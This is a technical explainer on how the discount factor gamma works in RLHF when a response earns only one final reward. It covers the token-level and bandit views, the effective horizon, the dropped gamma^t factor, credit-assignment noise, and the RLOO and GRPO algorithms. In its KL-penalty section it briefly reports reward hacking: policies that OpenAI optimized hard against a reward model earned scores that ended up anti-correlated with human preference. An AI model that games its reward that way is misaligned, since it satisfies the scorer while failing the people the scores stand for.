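# How the discount factor shapes RLHF when the reward comes only at the end of a response

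## Writing a response as a series of decisions with one reward at the end

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on scores that stand in for human judgement. The model writes a response, a scoring system grades it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In most setups the score comes once, after the response is complete. Reinforcement learning typically weights delayed rewards with a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step between it and the present. A late reward counts in full when γ = 1, but when γ = 0.9, a reward nine steps away counts for about 39% of its size.

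For a language model, a step is normally a token, which is a word or part of a word. Responses can run to many thousands of tokens, so a discount that looks mild per token can be severe over a whole response. People often confuse two possible effects of discounting. It can change the goal of training, because a positive reward that shrinks with every token is worth more after a short response than after a long one. Or it can leave the goal unchanged and affect only how credit for the score fades as it passes back to earlier tokens.

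### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI prepared for reinforcement learning on its InstructGPT models. Human labelers wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs one number.

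Training then repeats a loop. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset (InstructGPT had about 31,000, all from users of OpenAI's API). The policy, which is the language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, samples a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the updated policy responds to the next prompt. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that such a run usually takes thousands or millions of batches.

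### Each token as an action

A model might answer the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney." This response plausibly has ten tokens: *Australia*, *'s*, *capital*, *is*, *Canberra*, the comma, *not*, *Sydney*, the full stop and an invisible end-of-sequence token.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats writing a response as a Markov decision process, the usual formal model of a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state. The episode ends at the end-of-sequence token, after which there are no more rewards. For example, if the state at step 5 is the question followed by "Australia's capital is" and the action is *Canberra*, the state at step 6 is the same text with *Canberra* added.

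The transition is deterministic. If the policy picks *Canberra*, that word is always added to the response, whereas a robot that tries to step forward may slip. All the randomness in the process comes from the policy's sampling.

The final reward, $R$, is the single score that arrives with the end-of-sequence token. In the example, $r_1$ to $r_9$ are zero and $r_{10} = R$. An early OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), states in a footnote that the reward model scores only entire summaries, the episode stops at the end token, and the discount factor is 1. Rafailov and colleagues leave γ out of their definition and remark that RLHF typically does not use discounting.

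Training runs also cap the length of a response, so some responses stop before they reach an end token. Reward models give unpredictable scores to text that breaks off. Lambert's remedy is to score only the responses that finish and penalize the others for running too long.

### From one score to an update

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given token onwards. For a response of $T$ tokens,

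$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T .$$

In words, it is everything still to come, with later rewards shrunk more. If the only non-zero reward is the last one, all but one of the terms vanish:

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R .$$

When γ = 1, the return is $R$ for every $t$, so every token in the response has the same return. If the Canberra answer earns a reward of 1, then *Canberra*, the comma and the full stop each have a return of 1.

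The value function gives the return to expect from a state:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right].$$

The value of a partial response is the average return over all the ways the current policy might finish it. When a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and γ = 1, this value is the probability that the policy will go on to get the answer right. Nobody knows the value function exactly, so some algorithms, such as PPO, train another network, called a critic, to estimate it.

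The advantage measures how much better a particular token was than the policy's average choice at that point. With $Q(s_t, a_t)$ for the expected return after choosing token $a_t$,

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

Because the transition is deterministic, the first term is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. A token's advantage is therefore any immediate reward, plus the discounted value of the text with the token added, minus the value of the text without it.

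Suppose the policy has a 70% chance of answering this question correctly when it starts writing. The values below are invented and use γ = 1 and a final reward of 1.

| Step | Token | Reward | Return | Value before the token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 's | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | capital | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | is | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | Canberra | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.25 |
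| 6 | , | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 7 | not | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 8 | Sydney | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 9 | . | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | end token | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The return is the same in every row, but the advantage varies. Most of the credit goes to *Canberra*, while the comma has a slightly negative advantage because it opens a second clause in which the policy could still contradict itself. The advantages add up to 0.30, which is the final reward minus the expected reward of 0.70 at the start. When γ = 1, the same relationship holds for any response because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Only the reward column is available during training, and credit assignment is the problem of working out something like the last column from it.

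The policy gradient turns these numbers into a change of weights. With $\theta$ for the policy's weights and $J$ for the expected return from the start of a response,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes token $a_t$ more likely. The weight $\Psi_t$ scales the step in that direction, and a negative weight reverses it.

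The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so an algorithm can estimate the gradient of the expected reward by sampling responses and averaging. The transition probabilities drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the model's weights.

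In its simplest form, without discounting, $\Psi_t$ is the total reward of the response. There are two standard ways to make the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The first counts only the rewards that come after a token, since a token can't influence what came before it. This changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end. The second subtracts a baseline that depends on the state but not on the chosen token. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, and the baseline cancels on average. With the value function as the baseline, $\Psi_t$ becomes an estimate of the advantage.

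### One action or ten

The same situation can be described more simply as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one choice per round. The learner sees a context, picks an action, and receives a reward, and then the round ends. Here the prompt is the context and the complete ten-token response is one action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the bandit view has no state space and no transitions. There are therefore no steps over which to apply a per-token discount, and γ has no effect because the reward immediately follows the only action.

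When γ = 1 and the final reward is the only one, the two views give the same raw gradient. Every token carries the same weight $R$, and the token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

In practice, RLHF mixes the bandit and token-by-token views. The InstructGPT paper calls its setup a "bandit environment", but its method trains a value function and applies a penalty at each token. Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction in learning the reward as if for a bandit and then optimizing it token by token.

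Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that treating each token as a separate decision often adds nothing. They study reasoning models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and has no critic. In that setup, the state is only a record of past actions, and the algorithm spreads the final score evenly over all tokens. They argue that these two assumptions reduce the process to a contextual bandit, in which the tokens together form one large action. In their experiments on mathematics and number puzzles, repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own outputs, sorted into right and wrong, did about as well as GRPO.

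The argument looks sound for algorithms that give every token the same number, but nothing about text generation requires an algorithm to do that. The half-written responses in the table above differ in value, and a good critic would assign them different values. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) instead criticizes the bandit view, in which a policy maps a prompt directly to a distribution over whole sentences, for missing that the model writes one token at a time. The choice of view matters for the discount factor because discounting can have an effect only in the token-level view.

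### Reward models and verifiers

The final reward can come from a learned judge or from a program. A reward model learns from pairs of responses to one prompt, where a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. Only the difference counts, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. For both the summarization models and InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that human-written reference texts averaged zero. A response that the reward model rates below that average then gets a negative final reward.

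These scores only approximate human judgement. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which labelers agreed with one another, about 73% to 77%. In OpenAI's summarization work, labelers made small edits that improved summaries. When such an edit also shortened the summary, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher in 62.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. A preference for longer text can therefore come from the reward itself, before γ has any effect.

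A verifier is a program that checks correctness. In the setup that Samineni and colleagues describe, it returns 1 if the end of the response contains the right solution and 0 otherwise. In the example, it might check whether the stated answer is "Canberra". The score has no arbitrary zero point, and polished prose does not raise it. But a verifier works only where somebody can write the check, which in practice has meant mostly mathematics and code, and it scores a lucky guess as highly as a careful derivation. In *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert notes that the same policy-gradient algorithms work with both sources of reward.

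### The KL penalty

The reward at the end is often not the only one, because policies learn to exploit reward models. In the summarization study, OpenAI trained a series of policies against the same reward model, optimizing each more strongly than the last. Labelers found that light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, their ratings fell below the predicted ones, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

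The usual restraint is a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). It is a cost for departing from the probabilities of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge, and it discourages the policy from settling on one stock response. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the common per-token form:

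$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} & \text{if } t < T \\[2ex] R - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. (The InstructGPT paper's training objective also contains a γ, but that one weights a term for ordinary pretraining text and has nothing to do with discounting.)

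Suppose the policy gives *Canberra* a probability of 0.9 where the reference model gave it 0.6, the two models give every other token the same probability, and β = 0.1. Then step 5 carries a reward of about −0.04. The first five tokens now have a return of 0.96 and the last five still have 1, even with γ = 1. On a single token, the term can also be a small bonus, when the policy samples a token to which it gives a lower probability than the reference model does, but the term's average over the policy's own samples is never positive.

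PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, as in the formula. GRPO usually adds it to the training loss as a separate term instead, so it isn't part of the return and γ doesn't affect it. Lambert observes that when the reward comes from a verifier, developers often weaken or remove the penalty because they think a correctness check leaves less to exploit. Without the penalty or any intermediate bonuses, the score at the end token is the only reward in the episode.

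## How γ sets the effective horizon, and why it is usually 1

When the only reward, $R$, comes at the end of a response, a token $d = T - t$ steps before the end has a return of $\gamma^d R$. Researchers usually describe how far a discount factor extends by its effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999.

### Where the effective horizon comes from

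Suppose a task pays a reward of 1 at every step and never ends. Its return is

$$S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots$$

Everything after the first term is the whole sum again, multiplied by γ. So $S = 1 + \gamma S$, and

$$S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, an endless stream of rewards of 1 per step is worth 100, the same as 100 rewards counted in full and none after that. The discount can also be read as a 1% chance that the task ends after each step. The task then lasts 100 steps on average, and $0.99^d$ is the probability that it lasts long enough to reach a reward $d$ steps away.

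The horizon isn't a cut-off. For γ close to 1, a reward exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away still keeps about 37% of its value, and the weight goes on falling by the same proportion with each further step. The half-life, the distance at which a reward loses half its value, is perhaps easier to picture:

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \gamma} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-\gamma}.$$

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight at 100 tokens | Weight at 1,000 tokens | Weight at 10,000 tokens |
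|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻²²³ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

At γ = 0.95, the start of a paragraph (about 100 tokens of English) gets less than 1% of the reward that arrives at its end. At the start of a long chain of reasoning, the discounted reward is so small that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to zero. Even at γ = 0.999, almost none of the reward remains after discounting over 10,000 tokens. To keep half the reward over that distance, γ would have to be about 0.99993.

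Because the discount applies per token, the total discount across a passage also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If one tokenizer splits the same passage into twice as many tokens as another, the total discount is squared.

### Changing the goal and changing the weights

*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles for γ. It defines the objective and acts as a damping coefficient that limits how much estimates of the future influence the current update. Both roles have a simple form when the only reward comes at the end of the response.

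The objective is the expected return from the first token. A response of length $T$ is worth $\gamma^{T-1}R$ from there, so the policy that training aims for is the one that maximizes

$$J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T-1} R\right].$$

Discounting can change which behaviour counts as best. Suppose a model can solve a problem with a quick method that takes 200 tokens and succeeds half the time, or a careful method that takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time. With γ = 1, the quick method is worth 0.50 and the careful one 0.90. With γ = 0.999, they are worth 0.41 and 0.33, so the method that fails more often has the higher value. More data or better optimization would not undo this change.

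A milder discount might not change the ranking. At γ = 0.9999, the same two methods are worth 0.81 and 0.49. If responses can't exceed 1,000 tokens, this γ reduces any reward by at most about 10%, so it can reverse the order of two methods only when their expected rewards are within about 10% of each other.

γ's other role is to scale each token's update. In the simplest policy gradient, a token at distance $d$ from the end gets the weight $\gamma^d R$, which is large for the last tokens and small for the first. This fading is not part of the discounted objective, whose exact gradient weights all tokens in a response equally.

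### The factor that implementations drop

The return $G_t$ discounts rewards by their distance from token $t$. The objective discounts them by their distance from the start of the response. To convert one into the other, the exact policy gradient multiplies each token's term by one more power of γ:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

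(The literature calls this the $\gamma^t$ factor, since it usually counts steps from zero.) With only a final reward, $G_t = \gamma^{T-t}R$, and the powers combine:

$$\gamma^{t-1} \cdot \gamma^{T-t} R = \gamma^{T-1} R .$$

Under the exact gradient, every token in a response gets the same weight regardless of its position $t$, and discounting only makes that weight smaller for longer responses.

Most implementations leave the factor out. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, list a series of widely used code libraries that train the critic on discounted returns but don't discount the policy's updates to match. For the ten-token Canberra answer with a reward of 1, and before subtracting any baseline, the weights are:

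| Token | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9, exact gradient | γ = 0.9, factor dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (step 1) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Canberra (step 5) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| end token (step 10) | 1 | 0.39 | 1 |

The omission therefore causes credit to fade towards the start of a response. In this example, the fading is also unhelpful, because *Canberra* determines whether the answer is right but gets less credit than the full stop.

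Dropping the factor doesn't restore the undiscounted objective, because at any point in a response the weights still favour next tokens that lead to the reward sooner. If a model could set its probabilities separately for every possible partial response, dropping the factor would change only how fast it learns at each position, and the best policy would be the same as for the exact discounted gradient. But a real network uses the same parameters for all positions, so an update that improves the last sentence may slightly damage the first. Without the factor, training resolves such conflicts in favour of the last sentence. If all responses had the same length, the exact gradient would be the undiscounted one multiplied by a constant, which a higher learning rate could cancel, but the common version without the factor would still favour late tokens.

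It is unclear what the common update optimizes in general, and Zhang and colleagues describe the question as open. They credit earlier work by Thomas (2014) and by Nota and Thomas (2020) with recognizing the mismatch and its theoretical drawbacks.

They also compared the two versions on 12 tasks, each combining one of two simulated running robots with a particular discount, using PPO for training. The version without the factor did better in 8 of the 12, even when judged by the discounted return, which the exact version is meant to maximize. The researchers then built variants in which the reward changes sign at the first step where the discount has fallen below 0.05. For γ = 0.95 that is step 59, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Good behaviour after the change looked nothing like good behaviour before it, but what happened after the change hardly affected the discounted return. In these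 variants the version without the factor lost by a large margin in 10 of 12 tasks. Their explanation is that dropping the factor amounts to assuming that all steps are equally important for learning. That assumption helps when the network can learn something useful about early steps from late ones, and hurts when it can't.

These results don't carry over directly to language models. A robot that earns rewards throughout an episode has returns of roughly similar size at each step, so restoring the exact factor would give the later steps almost no weight and shift emphasis towards early actions. When a language model's response has only a final reward, the returns grow towards the end, so restoring the factor would even them out and remove the emphasis on late tokens.

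### Why endless tasks need a discount and responses do not

In a task that never ends, a policy that earns 1 per step and one that earns 2 per step both have an infinite return if γ = 1, so the objective can't rank them. With γ = 0.99, their returns are 100 and 200. More generally, if γ < 1 and no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, no return exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

A discount also helps with learning values in such tasks. A common method updates a state's estimated value using $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $r$ is the reward and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. This multiplies any error in $V(s')$ by γ. If γ is below 1, repeating the update for every state makes the estimates converge to the true values, even when the states form loops and there is no final state to start from.

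Every generated response ends, at the latest when it reaches the length cap, and the undiscounted return is just $R$. The states can't form loops because each token makes the text longer, so one could in principle compute all the values exactly by working backwards from complete responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of design choices in this kind of training, gives finite length as the reason γ = 1 is mathematically sound for text generation.

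Another, more practical reason to set γ = 1 is that users mostly care whether the answer is correct or whether they like it. The undiscounted reward is closer to what they want, unless they also value brevity in exactly the proportion that γ implies.

### The case for a lower γ anyway

Someone who wants the best undiscounted result might still train with γ = 0.99, because the discounted problem is easier to learn from limited data. Wang and colleagues describe this use of γ as a choice about estimation and cite Amit and colleagues (2020) for the view that it acts as a regularizer. A regularizer restricts a model to keep it from fitting noise, which makes the model less accurate in principle but more reliable in practice. Here the restriction is to ignore the far future. This biases the estimates, because distant rewards matter, but makes them vary less from one sample to the next.

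If each step's reward carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of an endless discounted return is $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. That is about 500 times $\sigma^2$ for γ = 0.999 and about 50 times for γ = 0.99. When actions mainly affect the next hundred steps, using the lower value would lose little and cut the variance to about a tenth.

Zhang and colleagues also tested this, but judged the policies by undiscounted return. They tried critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 on six simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs for each setting. The best value was always below 1, and 1 usually performed worse. Lower variance was only part of the reason. Values below 1 still did better when they switched to a critic that learns from one step at a time, which is much less exposed to noise from the distant future. They then gave the critic additional sampled transitions, which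 should reduce noise further. This was mostly harmless with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 1 performance fell sharply on four of the six tasks. They suggest that features that predict the undiscounted return are harder for a network to learn, so the network generalizes worse to states it has not trained on. Consistent with this, in a small simulation that they could calculate exactly, without sampling noise, randomly chosen features fitted the value function less well as γ rose.

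The argument from variance looks weak when the only reward comes at the end of a response. The discount shrinks the average and the spread of a token's return by the same factor. At γ = 0.99, it multiplies both the signal and the noise by about 0.00004 for a token 1,000 tokens before the end. In the robot tasks, discounting discards noisy distant rewards and keeps informative nearby ones, but a response that earns nothing until the end token has no nearby rewards to keep.

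Setting γ below 1 could even make the critic harder to train. When γ = 1 and a verifier supplies the reward, the critic has to predict only the probability that the response will turn out correct. Discounting makes the value also depend on how many tokens remain, so the critic must predict that too. Whether this makes training harder in practice has to be tested, and experiments on robots can't settle it.

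It may also be a mistake to use a single γ for all situations. In AdaGamma, a small network sets a separate discount for each state, between 0.900 and 0.999. Wang and colleagues train this network so that a one-step estimate matches a return measured over several steps. Training it to make the critic's one-step predictions more accurate fails, because the network can reduce the error by shrinking the discount, which makes the prediction depend less on an uncertain future. In the experiments, a network trained this way produced nearly the same discount for every state. On a simulated navigation task, PPO's average reward rose from 22.6 with a fixed discount to 26.3 with AdaGamma. A version of the method built on another algorithm also beat its fixed-discount counterpart in a four-week trial on the platform of the delivery company JD Logistics.

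The method would need changes to suit long responses, because the discounts multiply across tokens. Even if the network output its maximum discount of 0.999 at every token, the final reward would be multiplied by 0.00005 for the first of 10,000 tokens, as in the table above.

### Does a horizon mean anything with only a final reward?

In a post titled *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that people could simply mark individual tokens as good or bad. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing soon after OpenAI published its 2020 work on summarization, said this sounded like OpenAI's method with a horizon of 1. The commenter took the horizon to be the number of steps over which credit assignment has to work, and said that in OpenAI's case this was the length of the text.

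Nostalgebraist replied that a horizon or discount factor "no longer makes sense" as an adjustable setting when the only reward comes at the end, as in OpenAI's work or in the game-playing program AlphaGo. The horizon could stay in the equations as a variable, but there would be no reason to set it below the length of the episode. A horizon $n$ steps shorter than the episode would only make the value of the first $n$ steps zero. With a horizon of 1, the policy would stay identical to the original language model until the last token, which would get all the credit for the reward. The commenter agreed.

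The reply is persuasive. It concerns a hard cut-off, but a strong discount has nearly the same effect. At γ = 0.95, the first 900 tokens of a 1,000-token response each get less than 0.6% of the reward, even though they affect the final score as much as any others. If rewards were frequent, the model could still learn from nearby ones, but with a single reward at the end, a short horizon removes the learning signal from most of the response.

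This argument assumes, as stated in the thread, that all episodes have the same length. For equal lengths, discounting multiplies every response's reward by the same constant and can't change which response is best. But in OpenAI's paper an episode ends at the end token, so lengths can differ, and then γ does affect the goal. Someone who wants shorter text has a reason to set it below 1. With a per-token KL penalty, discounting also keeps the beginning of a response closer to the original model than the end, because an early token's own penalty counts in full while the final reward is much reduced by the time it reaches that token. This is a gradual version of the policy that nostalgebraist called dumb.

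The commenter's definition also still holds, because it describes the task rather than a setting of the algorithm. A 10,000-token response poses a harder credit assignment problem than a ten-token one at any γ, and lowering γ doesn't move the decisive token any later in the response.

### Settings in use

According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1. For robot control, Wang and colleagues give 0.99 or 0.995 as the typical fixed values in standard algorithms.

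| Work | What it trained | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarization paper (2020) | Language models, scored by a reward model | 1 |
| Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Language models, scored by a verifier | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated robots | 0.95 to 1 tested with undiscounted scoring; best always below 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated robots and a live recommender system | Learned for each state, 0.900 to 0.999 |

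Open-Reasoner-Zero is an openly published recipe for training reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics. It has no KL penalty, so the verifier's score is the only reward. Hu and colleagues set γ to 1, along with λ, which controls a separate decay in PPO's advantage estimates. They report that these values worked best for them, though they note that the values are usually considered suboptimal in traditional reinforcement learning. Their evidence is mostly about λ, for which they plot training runs at 1 and 0.95. For γ, they only remark that values below 1 penalize long-term reward, shorten responses and make it hard to improve final performance.

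So there is a sound argument for the default of 1, but published comparisons with lower values are limited. Yang and colleagues call the potential of a lower γ as a simple way to limit response length "largely unexplored". Current methods of controlling length add penalties to the reward and leave γ at 1. The survey proposes studying how the two approaches interact and whether combining them helps in practice.

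## Why one final score says little about each token

With γ = 1 and a single final reward, every token in a response has the same return. It therefore takes many responses to learn which tokens affected the score. How many depends on the response length and on γ, as a small example shows.

### One decisive token among 500

Suppose a response has $T$ tokens, each either 0 or 1, and the policy starts by choosing each one with a fair coin flip. The reward $R$ is 1 if one particular token, the decisive one, is a 1. Otherwise it is 0, and no other token makes any difference. Each position has its own parameter, which sets the probability of a 1 through the logistic function. The gradient of the log-probability of a sampled token $a_t$ is then $a_t - \tfrac12$. With the average reward of 1/2 as the baseline, token $t$ contributes

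$$g_t = \left(R - \tfrac12\right)\left(a_t - \tfrac12\right).$$

Both factors are always +1/2 or −1/2, so there are only four cases to check for the decisive token and any one of the others:

| Decisive token | Other token | Reward minus baseline | Gradient, decisive token | Gradient, other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1/2 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
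| 0 | 0 | −1/2 | +1/4 | +1/4 |

The decisive token's gradient is always +1/4, because the update makes 1 more likely when the token was a 1 and the response scored well, and makes 0 less likely when the token was a 0 and the response scored badly. The other token's gradient averages zero across responses, but in any single response it has the same magnitude as the decisive token's.

The true gradient therefore has length 1/4, all of it in the decisive token's direction. Averaging over $n$ responses leaves random noise in the other $T-1$ directions, with a typical combined length of

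$$\frac14\sqrt{\frac{T-1}{n}}.$$

The noise is as large as the signal when the batch has $n = T-1$ samples, which is 499 for a response of $T = 500$ tokens. With smaller batches, the average update still points in the right direction, but most of each update is noise. In this example the noise only moves parameters that don't matter, but in a language model all positions share weights, so the noise also disturbs the other tokens.

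The baseline helps, but only by a constant factor: without it, the number would be 999. Spreading the influence over more tokens makes the problem harder. If ten tokens each change the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the count rises to 4,999. An unreliable score also raises it. If the scorer reports the wrong result at random 30% of the time, one decisive token needs about 3,100 samples, which is one reason to expect learned reward models to give a weaker signal than verifiers. (A reward model's errors are often systematic, and more samples don't remove those.)

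Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that spreading one score over many tokens in preference-based training often gives high-variance gradients and unstable updates.

### The same case with γ = 0.95

In the common version of the policy gradient, which drops the extra power of γ, discounting multiplies the gradient of a token $d$ steps from the end by $\gamma^d$ (with the baseline discounted in the same way). This doesn't make any one token's gradient more reliable, but it does change how much noise the other tokens add compared with the decisive one. If the decisive token is $d$ steps from the end, the number of samples becomes

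$$n = \frac{1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots + \gamma^{2(T-1)}}{\gamma^{2d}} - 1 .$$

For γ = 0.95, the sum in the numerator is about 10.3 however long the response is. Most of the 500 tokens add almost no noise because their updates are close to zero. This helps a lot if the decisive token is among the last few, and about 16 samples are enough when it is five steps from the end. But if it is 100 steps from the end, its own update is also close to zero, and about 293,000 samples are needed.

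| γ | Decisive token 5 steps from the end | 100 steps from the end | First of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 499 | 499 |
| 0.995 | 104 | 270 | 14,800 |
| 0.95 | 16 | 293,000 | 2 × 10²³ |

At γ = 0.95, discounting helps only if the decisive token is at most 37 steps from the end. A milder discount of 0.995 helps over roughly the last 160 tokens and costs less elsewhere. Someone who knew where the decisive choices fall could pick γ to match. Without that knowledge, discounting is a poor bet: if the decisive token is equally likely to be anywhere, the average number of samples is lowest at γ = 1. (This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it holds for any fixed set of weights by position, not only for powers of γ.)

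The exact discounted gradient does not have this fading. It needs 499 samples at any γ because every response in the example has the same length.

So a discount reduces noise only where the decisive choices come late, and often they probably come earlier. In a mathematics solution, the choice of method may determine whether the answer is correct long before the model writes the final number.

### How RLOO and GRPO give every token the same advantage

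Two widely used algorithms accept this noise and don't try to tell tokens apart. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) builds on REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient that weights a response by its reward minus a baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied it to RLHF. The policy writes $K$ responses to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each of them. The baseline for each response is the average score of the others:

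$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j .$$

The algorithm then uses $A_i$ as the weight for every token in response $i$. The baseline leaves out the response's own score because it must not depend on the response it is used to evaluate. Lambert shows that $A_i$ equals $K/(K-1)$ times the difference between the response's score and the average score of the whole group. That factor is the same for every response, so a change in the learning rate could cancel it.

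GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes the training of a mathematics model with 64 responses per question. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)} .$$

Again, every token in the response gets $A_i$. For four responses of which one is correct, the advantages are:

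| Response | Reward | RLOO, every token | GRPO, every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| B, C and D | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

If response B contains a correct derivation followed by a mistake in the last line, every token of the derivation still gets B's negative advantage. Likewise, the tokens of a pointless detour in response A get A's positive advantage. These errors cancel only over many responses, as in the toy case.

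GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each question, which changes how much each question counts. When half the responses to a question are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. When only one of 64 responses is right, it gets about +7.9. If all the responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

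Neither formula contains γ. The RLOO formula still has no γ when there is a KL penalty, because the algorithm sums the penalty over the whole response and combines it with the score before computing the advantage. A developer could still add a discount in two ways, which have different effects.

One way to apply the discount factor is to multiply each response's score by $\gamma^{T-1}$, where $T$ is its length in tokens, before comparing the group. Every token in a response still gets the same advantage, but the training objective changes. With $\gamma = 0.999$, two correct answers to the same question, of 200 and 1,000 tokens, would have their scores reduced from 1 to 0.82 and 0.37. RLOO would then give them advantages of +0.45 and −0.45, so training would discourage the longer answer even though it is correct.

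The alternative is to leave the scores unchanged and multiply the shared advantage by $\gamma^{T-t}$ at each token. Earlier tokens then receive less credit or blame. A good critic could identify the tokens that mattered, but neither of these methods can, because each uses only length or position.

### Why the scheme works anyway

The toy case overstates the noise because it treats every token as a fair coin flip. Most tokens that a trained language model writes are nearly certain, so they add little noise. A token that takes its likelier value with probability $p$ adds $4p(1-p)$ times as much noise as a fair coin flip, which is 0.4% at $p = 0.999$. If 100 of the 500 tokens are fair coin flips, including the decisive one, and the other 400 have $p = 0.999$, about 101 samples are enough.

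In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used entropy to measure how open each choice of token is. Entropy is zero when the next token is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The model Qwen3-8B wrote over a million tokens on competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a coin flip. Typical high-entropy tokens were words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction. Low-entropy tokens mostly completed words, code or formulas.

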